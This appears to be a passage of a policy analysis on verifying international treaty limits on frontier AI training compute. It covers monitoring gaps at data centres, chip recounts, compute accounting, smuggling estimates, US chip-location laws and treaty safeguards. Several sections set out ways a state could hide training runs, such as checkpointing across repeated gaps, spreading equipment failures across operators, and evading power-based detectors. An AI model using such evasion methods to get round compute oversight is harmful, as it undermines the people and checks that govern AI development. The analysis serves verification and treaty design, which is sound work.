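
Training the largest models now takes far more compute than this. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest models of 2025 at a few times 10²⁶. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the compute needed for frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. If that pace has held since GPT-4, a frontier run in late 2026 takes over 10²⁷ FLOP, and the hidden run would be less than 1% of that. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability,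 so 10²⁵ FLOP now produces a more capable model than it did in 2023.

How serious the gap is therefore depends on the limit that a treaty sets. Under the strictest proposal, a three-day gap would be long enough for a forbidden run. That is shorter than the IAEA's shortest conversion time, which is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal. Baker and colleagues target only compute use on the scale of thousands of chips for several months, and suggest that a practical agreement might start at hundreds of thousands of chips. Under such an agreement, nobody would monitor this data centre.

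A state that already had a small secret data centre could gain the most from a monitoring gap at a large one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that such a state would also want to use monitored clusters, because they hold most of the compute.

### Counting the chips again

Inspectors who came back after 30 days could re-verify the chips fairly quickly. By the IAEA's sampling formula, checking 295 serial numbers would give a 95% chance of noticing that 100 of the 10,000 chips were missing. The strictest proposal applies to any set of chips as powerful as 16 H100s, and inspectors would have to check about 1,700 serial numbers to have the same chance of noticing that 16 chips were missing. They would also need to test or open some chips, since a casing with the right number might contain a dud or an altered chip. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's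 report, which MIRI also published, lists examining chips for tampering among the inspectors' tasks.

Random recalls could also help with chips outside the building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests asking owners at short notice to return randomly chosen chips. An owner who had lent or sold a chip would struggle to produce it in time.

A complete count shows that all the chips are there now but, as with borrowed uranium, not that they were there throughout the month. Intact chips could also have computed anything while the monitoring was off.

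The network cabling raises the same problem. Suppose the agreement had split the chips into groups of 128. In 30 days at 40% utilisation, one group can do about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly an eightieth of what all the chips could do together. If somebody had joined the groups during the gap and separated them again, inspectors would find the cabling as they left it. A passive seal on the network equipment would help, because it needs no power and could survive a failure that stopped every camera. If the seal were intact, inspectors could conclude that probably no group had contributed to a run much larger than 10²³ FLOP. But Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at training across slow connections, which would weaken this limit.

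### Rebuilding the month from records

To learn what the chips did, inspectors could treat time on the chips much as they treat nuclear material. In 30 days 10,000 chips have 7.2 million chip-hours. In each of them the chip was idle, did declared work or did something else:

unaccounted chip-hours = total − idle − verified declared work

Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how developers could use it to prove that they had not trained a large model. If verified records of their computing work accounted for the full capacity of their data centres, no capacity would be left for a hidden training run.

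Electricity meters on the servers would show which chips were idle. If the meters had failed along with the cameras, inspectors would have to assume that every chip might have been working. They could then estimate how many chip-hours the declared work had needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (top speed × best realistic utilisation)

A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second can do at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. Suppose the operator declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of work, inspectors verify all of it, and they assume that a good operator reaches 50% utilisation:

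9 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) = 5 million chip-hours

That leaves 2.2 million chip-hours, enough for about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden work. Inspectors have accounted for 69% of the month. That is enough to rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which requires 23%, but not a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which requires 92%.

The operator may still have done nothing wrong. If its chips had run at 35% utilisation, the declared work would have taken all 7.2 million chip-hours. The missing 2.2 million chip-hours are therefore like the material unaccounted for at a reprocessing plant. Baker and colleagues suggest shrinking the difference by helping honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, and perhaps compensating them. They also describe checking whether the chips' power use matched the declared work, but this requires sensors that were running at the time.

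The calculation assumes that inspectors can verify the declared work by re-running parts of it. For that they need the original data, including users' questions to the model, some of which are private. To protect confidentiality, Baker and colleagues suggest that operators might keep such data for only a short time, "perhaps days". If the operator had kept five days of data, inspectors could re-run about a sixth of the month's work and so account for about 0.8 million chip-hours. The unverified remainder would be enough for more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

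Privacy is the main obstacle to keeping the data longer, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model. An agreement could require operators to keep all the data after a monitoring failure until inspectors had returned. The state would hold the data, as Iran held the camera recordings. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes it a principle that confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form.

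Re-running a computation may also fail to reproduce the original result exactly, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can produce slightly different totals. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking AI training, concludes that exact replay is difficult in the optimised systems that developers use, and that proving the whole training run cryptographically still takes too much computing power for routine use on large models. Inspectors would therefore have to accept approximate matches, which leaves some room for a false declaration. Baker and colleagues think exact replay is feasible when a model is only answering questions, if the operator fixes the order of the work and uses whole-number arithmetic.

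Staff would also remember some of what happened during the month. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP is about half the size of GPT-4's, and OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors outside Microsoft. Baker and colleagues propose interviews and whistleblower protections, which would work even if every camera had failed. They are unsure how reliable these methods would be, because a state could use a small, loyal team. They also expect the number of people needed to fall as AI systems take over more of the work.

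### How a hidden training run differs from missing uranium

Ordinary chemistry cannot create or destroy uranium or plutonium, so inspectors can compare the amount they find with the amount they once measured. After North Korea emptied its fuel pond, the plutonium in the rods still had to be somewhere. Even the uranium that bombs scattered in Iran is still in the dust and rubble.

If a nuclear plant had enriched uranium beyond its declared level, inspectors could take swipe samples and find the particles months later. An hour of hidden AI training, however, leaves a chip in the same state as an hour of permitted work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors at a data centre "would find no physical traces distinguishing between permitted and prohibited computations", whereas at a nuclear plant they can measure enrichment. It therefore calls for technology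 that monitors computation as it happens.

The training run does leave a product, the model's weights, but they need not stay in the building. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Baker and colleagues mention a two-terabyte drive that sells for $90, which would hold fourteen copies. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could also monitor data traffic in and out of a data centre to prevent the removal of weights, but this monitoring would be off during the gap too.

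Because model weights can be copied, finding them also settles less than finding missing nuclear material. If inspectors find a missing cylinder of 60% enriched uranium and its contents match their records, they have accounted for that material. If they find undeclared weights, they have proof of a violation but cannot tell how many other copies exist. Finding no weights is only weak evidence of compliance, because the operator could have copied the files elsewhere and then deleted them.

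A state still needs chips to use the weights, so inspectors have another chance to detect the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a system in which operators could produce receipts showing that a model in use had gone through approved training. A model trained during the gap would have no such receipt, so its owner would have to run it on unmonitored chips or disguise it as something else. This would make it hard to offer the model to millions of people. It would be less of an obstacle to a state using the model on a small scale, and Baker and colleagues are not sure that a model has to run at a large scale to be dangerous.

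### The argument that compute is easier to re-verify

Chips are in some ways easier to monitor than nuclear material. They are separate objects with serial numbers, they can sign records of their work, and large clusters use a lot of power. The UN's report similarly argues that frontier AI needs large physical resources that are easier to monitor than data and algorithms.

Chips can be counted without measurement error, so after a monitoring gap inspectors can regain full knowledge of a data centre's stock, which they often cannot do at a plant that handles powders and liquids. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use today, though it notes that inspections are labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. But a count would not show what was done with the chips during the month they were unwatched.

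Signed records could in principle cover that month. A digital signature shows that the holder of a key produced a record and that nobody has altered it since. Baker and colleagues outline a method that would also stop an operator from deleting records it did not want inspectors to see. The chip that signs the records is the weak point. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security technology. Unless the chips are tamper-proof, inspectors would have to examine a random sample for signs of interference. But the state would have had physical access to the chips that month, with no cameras running. Signed records would therefore be most useful if only some of the monitoring equipment had failed, for example if the data link was down but the cameras and seals kept working, as at Zaporizhzhia.

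The grid company's electricity records give an independent check, since they may survive a failure inside the data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, which over 30 days is 7,200 megawatt-hours. If the grid company had delivered only 720 megawatt-hours, the chips could not have done much more than a tenth of the work, or about 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit is approximate, because chips do more work per unit of energy when they run more slowly. Inspectors would also have to rule out on-site generators and trust that the state had not altered the company's figures.

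If the records instead show the full 7,200 megawatt-hours, they prove that the chips were busy, but not what they were doing. Satellite images of a large data centre have the same limitation as those of the plume over the Yongbyon reactor. Koopmanschap and Barten note that it is hard even to identify an AI data centre from its power use alone, because factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads of 10 megawatts.

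More detailed power records can reveal more. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a detector that measures the current flowing into a chip and raises an alarm when the pattern does not fit the declared work. The paper also cites earlier research that used power consumption to limit how much compute could have been hidden. That limit became much tighter once inspectors could re-run the declared work. Combining power records with re-runs is promising for a monitoring gap, provided that the power sensors kept recording and the operator kept its data.

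The detector raised an alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI, so an alarm, like a broken seal, shows that something undeclared happened but not that it was forbidden. According to the paper, some forms of evasion can reduce the detection rate to zero.

Judging by the proposals, a stock of chips is easier to re-verify than a stock of uranium, but it is harder to establish how the chips were used than how the uranium was used. How much harder depends on which records survive. With no records, the inspectors in this example could only say that the hidden work was at most about 10²⁵ FLOP, or twice that if the operator was very efficient. With a month of stored data and a working trusted computer to re-run it on, they could probably rule out all but a small hidden run.

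### Chips that stop when monitoring stops

An agreement could also limit what happens during a gap, because chips, unlike cylinders of uranium, can be switched off. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires the operator to power down any hardware that the treaty's technical body cannot monitor well enough. Inspectors or other approved means must then verify that it stays off. If inspectors could still confirm this during a camera failure, they would know that the chips had done no hidden computation.

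Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, also discuss licences that a chip needs to run. A regulator could license each chip for a certain amount of compute and renew the licence only while the monitoring was in order. With a licence for 10²⁰ FLOP each, the 10,000 chips could do at most 10²⁴ FLOP in total before they stopped, however long the gap lasted. At 40% utilisation the licences would run out after about three days.

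Such a lock would also harm innocent operators. A flood or power failure that cut off the cameras could shut down services that people relied on, and Baker and colleagues worry that whoever issued the licences could abuse the power to withhold them. Licensing would work only if the state could not break the lock. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that chips with better security would take at least two years to develop, and more than another year to make up most of the chips in use.

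## AI chips: how monitoring gaps would add up

A single 30-day gap at a data centre with 10,000 chips could hide a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. An agreement would cover many data centres for years, so inspectors would also have to judge how much compute all the gaps could hide together. Hidden compute can build up from repeated gaps at one site, ordinary equipment failures at thousands of sites, and chips that nobody recorded. As algorithms improve, the same amount of hidden compute can train a more capable model.

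### Repeated gaps at one site

An operator can pause a training run and resume it later. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the other numbers needed to continue training, so that they don't lose weeks of work if a chip fails. A cheating operator could save a checkpoint just before the cameras came back and resume during the next gap, at the same site or another one. If a checkpoint stores three four-byte numbers for each weight, a model with 70 billion weights needs 840 gigabytes, which fits on one cheap drive.

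The hidden work therefore depends on the total length of the gaps:

hidden FLOP = chips × top speed × utilisation × (total gap time − number of gaps × restart time)

At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each do about 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. Ten three-day gaps give 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as one 30-day gap. If the operator loses two hours per gap to loading the checkpoint and tidying up, that is 20 hours out of 720, or less than 3%. The same two hours would take up most of a three-hour gap, so very short outages matter much less.

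A rule that judges each gap separately would miss a forbidden run spread across several gaps. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and monitoring fails ten times for three days each. Inspectors would correctly conclude after each gap that it was too short to hide a forbidden run, although the ten gaps together could have hidden one. The IAEA faces a similar problem with protracted diversion, but a later inventory can reveal that uranium is missing, while counting chips would not reveal that they had done hidden work. Inspectors could set a new baseline for the chips after every gap, but the total unobserved FLOP would keep rising unless they found records that accounted for some of it.

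### Ordinary failures at many sites

If inspectors relied on 100,000 cameras, seals, network taps and sensors, and one in a thousand failed each year without a clear cause, there would be 100 unexplained failures a year, or about two a week. That would still be a good record, roughly in line with what the IAEA reports for its own equipment.

If the failures are independent, chance moves the yearly number up or down by about √100 = 10. A cheat who causes ten extra failures raises the expected total to 110, which is within this normal variation. If inspectors investigated every year with more than 116 failures, they would investigate about one in twenty years without cheating, and would notice this cheat about one time in four. If each of the ten extra failures left a site of 10,000 chips unmonitored for three days, the cheat would gain 10²⁵ FLOP of unmonitored computation.

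Inspectors could do better by counting failures for each operator. An operator with 5% of the devices should have about five failures a year. If all ten extra failures were at its sites, it would have about 15, and chance produces 15 or more only about once in 4,000 years. To avoid detection, a cheat would have to spread the failures over many operators or years, which is hard for a company but easier for a government that can instruct several companies.

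Uncertainty about the normal failure rate could help a cheat more than random variation in the number of failures would. Suppose an agreement covers 20 million chips that each report their location, and 0.1% stop reporting every year. Inspectors would lose track of 20,000 chips a year. If they knew the rate exactly, they would notice 1,000 stolen chips, because chance would typically change the yearly total by only about 140. If they knew only that the rate was between 0.08% and 0.12%, any total from 16,000 to 24,000 would seem normal, so the 1,000 stolen chips would not stand out. Nobody knows the rate even that well for equipment that has not been built yet.

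### Chips that nobody has located

Chips missing from the register add hidden capacity all year, whether or not any camera fails. As with Iran's centrifuge rotors, unrecorded production widens the range of possible stock sizes until the items wear out or someone finds them. AI chips can stay useful for a long time. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported that servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price.

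According to Koopmanschap and Barten, public data trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary use, since no treaty has required anyone to declare them. But an agreement that began today would start with a baseline that is uncertain by about that many chips.

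The best-studied part of the missing stock is the chips smuggled to China in breach of American export controls. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates the total through 2025 in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its computing power relative to Nvidia's H100. An estimate based on court cases and press reports about chips leaving legal channels gives about 530,000. Multiplying the number of black-market vendors in China by the amount each sells gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

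The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes between 10% and 80%. If the known cases involved 100,000 chips, the true total would be 125,000 at an 80% detection rate and 1 million at 10%. Even known cases can be unclear. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 resembles material unaccounted for at a nuclear plant, and it does not prove that any chips reached China.

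Other estimates measure different things. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) gives an assumption for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and a figure for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates the electrical power of the restricted hardware in China, and Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts that estimate into a number of chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counts only shipments it could document.

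| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Estimate | Range or basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled to China in 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk | H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | Restricted Nvidia hardware that has reached China | Over 1.5 gigawatts | Perhaps 1.5 to 2.1 million chips |
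| Institute for Progress | Chips smuggled in 2026 | 276,000 | Assumes 4% of planned American output |
| C4ADS | Documented shipments, 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments worth $13.4 million | Six months of government records |

The documented shipments probably contained only a few hundred chips, though C4ADS writes that the true volume is almost certainly higher. The SemiAnalysis figure is more recent than Epoch AI's, but converting it into chips assumes that the power figure covers only the chips. If it also covers the rest of the servers, the number of chips is lower. Nvidia says that recent court cases point to diversion of less than half of one percent, according to Tom's Hardware. Half a percent of 20.2 million chips would be about 100,000. But Nvidia's figure leaves out smuggling that never reached a court, and the company has a commercial interest in a low number.

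Trade statistics offer an independent check. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with smuggling, although customs offices can record the same shipment differently when it passes through a third country.

Bookkeeping mistakes can be as large as the number of chips smuggled. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted one company's chips, which had inflated its world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. A treaty body would have better records than outside researchers, but companies and governments would have reasons to mislead it.

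Growing production makes even a small error rate serious. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 million H100-equivalents are missing when a register opens, that manufacturers sell 20 million in its first year, and that it misses 1% of sales:

1 million + 1% × (20 + 50 + 125 million) ≈ 3 million

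The missing stock has tripled in three years, although the register recorded 99% of all new chips. Inspectors would also have to see old chips destroyed, since an owner could declare working chips as scrap.

What these chips could do depends on how many of them someone can gather in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find a data centre of about 10,000 H100s, mainly by its cooling equipment, if nobody is hiding it. The cooling units for 1,000 H100s look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A hidden site of 10,000 could do 10²⁵ FLOP every month even if no camera failed.

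### Laws on chip location

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for exported advanced chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had approved attaching the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the act was not yet law at that time.

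The requirement could turn out to be fairly weak. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to set the requirement and accepts "periodic on-site audits" as one of several mechanisms. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners can prepare for inspections unless they are random or come at very short notice. In a current criminal case that supports this point, American prosecutors allege that people connected with the server maker Supermicro used substitute servers and moved identification labels to deceive auditors, according to Tom's Hardware.

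The industry disputes whether chips can report their own location. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips but put nothing in writing. Since then, according to Eastland, Nvidia has announced that "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must install software that can show American auditors where the chips are. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but it does not show that the software would resist tampering by an owner.

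The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes another measure, a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 on remote use. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere in the world, that would give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than about 750 H100s' worth of compute. The rule adds up the chips in linked data centres, so a company cannot avoid it by splitting its capacity between buildings.

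The American measures should help establish where chips are, but they reveal little about what the chips compute and do not cover chips that China makes itself. An international agreement would need an equivalent register for Chinese production.

### Algorithms that need less compute

Because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, a fixed limit on gaps allows a more capable hidden model every year:

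value of a gap after t years = FLOP in the gap × gᵗ

Here g is the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using more than 200 tests of how well models predict text. The compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found a halving every 16 months for image recognition between 2012 and 2019 in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020).

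The table applies these rates to the 30-day gap. The last column shows how short a gap could, after three years, hide a model as capable as the 30-day gap can hide today, with the number of chips still at 10,000.

| Compute needed halves every | Yearly factor (g) | Value of 10²⁵ FLOP after three years, in today's FLOP | Equivalent gap after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 5 hours |
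| 8 months | 2.8 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 32 hours |
| 14 months | 1.8 | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 5 days |
| 16 months | 1.7 | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 6 days |

It is much less doubtful that the compute needed is falling than how fast it is falling. The estimates differ about thirtyfold after three years. They are also based on text prediction and image recognition, and nobody knows whether the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls at the same rate. An agreement might slow the trend, because researchers often test new methods with large training runs.

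Falling compute needs also make hidden sites harder to find. If compute needs halve every 8 months, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 4.4 × 10²³ in three years. A thousand H100s could do that in 13 days, and a hundred in about four months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part of verification to break down as thresholds fall.

The draft treaty that would ban the largest training runs also restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* explains that these restrictions cover progress in algorithms, which chip controls do not. They might also extend to research that would undermine inspectors' methods, such as work on training one model across many scattered data centres. Research on algorithms needs far less equipment than a large training run, so it is presumably harder to monitor.

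### A response time that shrinks

Growing compute can make a verification standard obsolete even without any gap. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause agreed between a leading country and one that is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes, the time it needs to catch up is roughly:

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

G is the distance between the two countries' AI abilities, δ is the share of that distance the follower closes each month by picking up the leader's methods, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. During the pause G stays the same, but a grows because the follower keeps adding chips, so the catch-up time T shrinks. In a fuller version of the model, where compute doubles every six months, T falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a violation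 would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later.

Gan also calculates when monitoring stops being worth its cost. If inspectors find a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month and have T months to find it, their chance of success is 1 − e^(−mT). In his example, m = 0.032 is just enough to deter the follower at the start, when it gives a 32% chance of discovery within 12 months. After two years, the same monitoring gives only a 17% chance because T is shorter. The countries must therefore pay for more monitoring to keep deterring the follower, and after about 19 months this costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

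These dates depend on invented values for what each country gains from cooperating or cheating, and Gan writes that some of these values are not based on evidence. The standard is also lenient, since a follower that cheats at the start, despite the deterrent, still gets away with it 68% of the time. The more robust result is that a fixed deadline for detection becomes less effective as compute grows, so an agreement would need either progressively shorter deadlines or an end date.

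### Overlapping methods

Overlapping methods help most when they fail for different reasons. Of the six approaches Baker and colleagues describe, three rely on equipment that a single power cut could stop, and the other three rely on people.

The main expense is the equipment. Baker and colleagues expect that the strongest network taps will need redesigned hardware around the chips, and that power sensors will need a separate trusted computer to check declared work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that international proposals depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist at the required standard. Whistleblower programmes are cheaper and closer to use. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House had not yet voted on it.

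Overlap protects mainly against accidents. A government that controls the building can switch off every device in it at once, and may be able to frighten the staff into silence. Methods that work from outside are therefore more useful than another camera. Researchers at Unemployment Labs, a non-profit, have shown one such method. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that they examined the published weights of Chinese models and recovered traces of the random numbers with which training began. The traces matched Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow to be sold to China. The method gave the right answer for 24 out of 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It needs no equipment on site, but it works only if inspectors obtain the weights, and a developer who knows about it could probably evade it by generating the starting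 numbers in another way.

### Deadlines for reporting a failure

An agreement could require operators to report a failure within a set time, and inspectors to respond within another. The right time depends on the size of the site:

longest tolerable gap = tolerated FLOP ÷ (chips × top speed × utilisation)

If the parties tolerate 10²⁴ FLOP in one gap, the gap can last almost three days at a site with 10,000 chips, seven hours at one with 100,000, and 42 minutes at one with a million. Inspectors are unlikely to reach a site in 42 minutes, so the largest sites would need resident inspectors or an automatic power-down. These measures, along with staff on duty day and night, would be the main costs.

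Strict deadlines may also make violations routine. If a site with a million chips reports late several times a year because of software faults, its government will get used to apologising and inspectors will get used to accepting the apologies. Deadlines help only if the report leads to further action, because a cheat would report on time, and a prompt report does not show what the chips did before the cameras came back.

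### A new baseline agreed in advance

The treaty could specify what happens after a gap, so that the parties do not have to negotiate it during a dispute. Inspectors might count a fixed sample of chips within days, open some of them, photograph the network cabling, and take custody of sealed copies of the operator's records. Iran and the IAEA negotiated such steps after the bombing, but their agreement lasted only ten weeks.

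This would cause little disruption at a small data centre but could interrupt commercial services at a large one, and it would expose the operator's records to inspectors from a rival country. A cheat who knew the procedure could also plan for it, and the parties might mistake a successful recount of the chips for evidence of what the chips had computed.

The treaty could guard against this by specifying what inspectors must assume about unobserved chip time. One option is to assume that all of it was used for forbidden work unless the operator proves otherwise.

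### A running total

An agreement could extend compute accounting from one site to a whole country. Inspectors would add up the unobserved FLOP from every gap, subtract any work they had verified afterwards, and count the rest against the country's allowance. When the allowance ran out, the country would have to accept more inspections or switch off some chips. This would address the problem of ten short gaps, because later gaps would count in the same way as the first.

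Large honest countries would suffer most. If a country has a million H100s and its monitoring fails 0.1% of the time, the unobserved total is:

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31,536,000 s ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year

That already exceeds a training limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, even if no one cheats. If the parties instead set allowances in proportion to the number of chips, the countries with the most chips could hide the most work. The parties could reduce the problem by counting only gaps at sites able to train a large model, but they would have to trust that small sites cannot work together.

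Inspectors would also have to decide whether old entries expire. A state can keep a checkpoint for years, and under a pause it does not go out of date, because nobody is allowed to build a better one. Inspectors should probably keep the entries for as long as the limit applies and increase their weight as algorithms improve. But estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much that the choice of rate could determine whether a country is found to have broken the agreement.

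### Limits on cluster size

A cap on the number of chips that can work together would limit how much computation could go undetected during any one monitoring gap. In three days, a cluster of 100,000 chips can do about 10²⁵ FLOP, and a cluster of 1,000 about 10²³. Operators could tolerate the cap when their chips mainly answer users' questions in text, but it would hinder scientific computing and permitted training much more.

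Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together, so monitoring may have to cover even fairly small data centres. Smaller clusters also create more places where something can fail. A million chips fit in ten sites of 100,000 or a thousand sites of 1,000, and the second arrangement needs a hundred times as many sets of cameras, seals and visits. Koopmanschap and Barten prefer to gather chips in monitored facilities, where an operator can cut the power to all of them from one point. Putting many small, separately wired clusters in one large building would combine the two approaches. Inspectors would then have few buildings to visit, but after every gap in monitoring they would need to be sure that nobody had connected the clusters.
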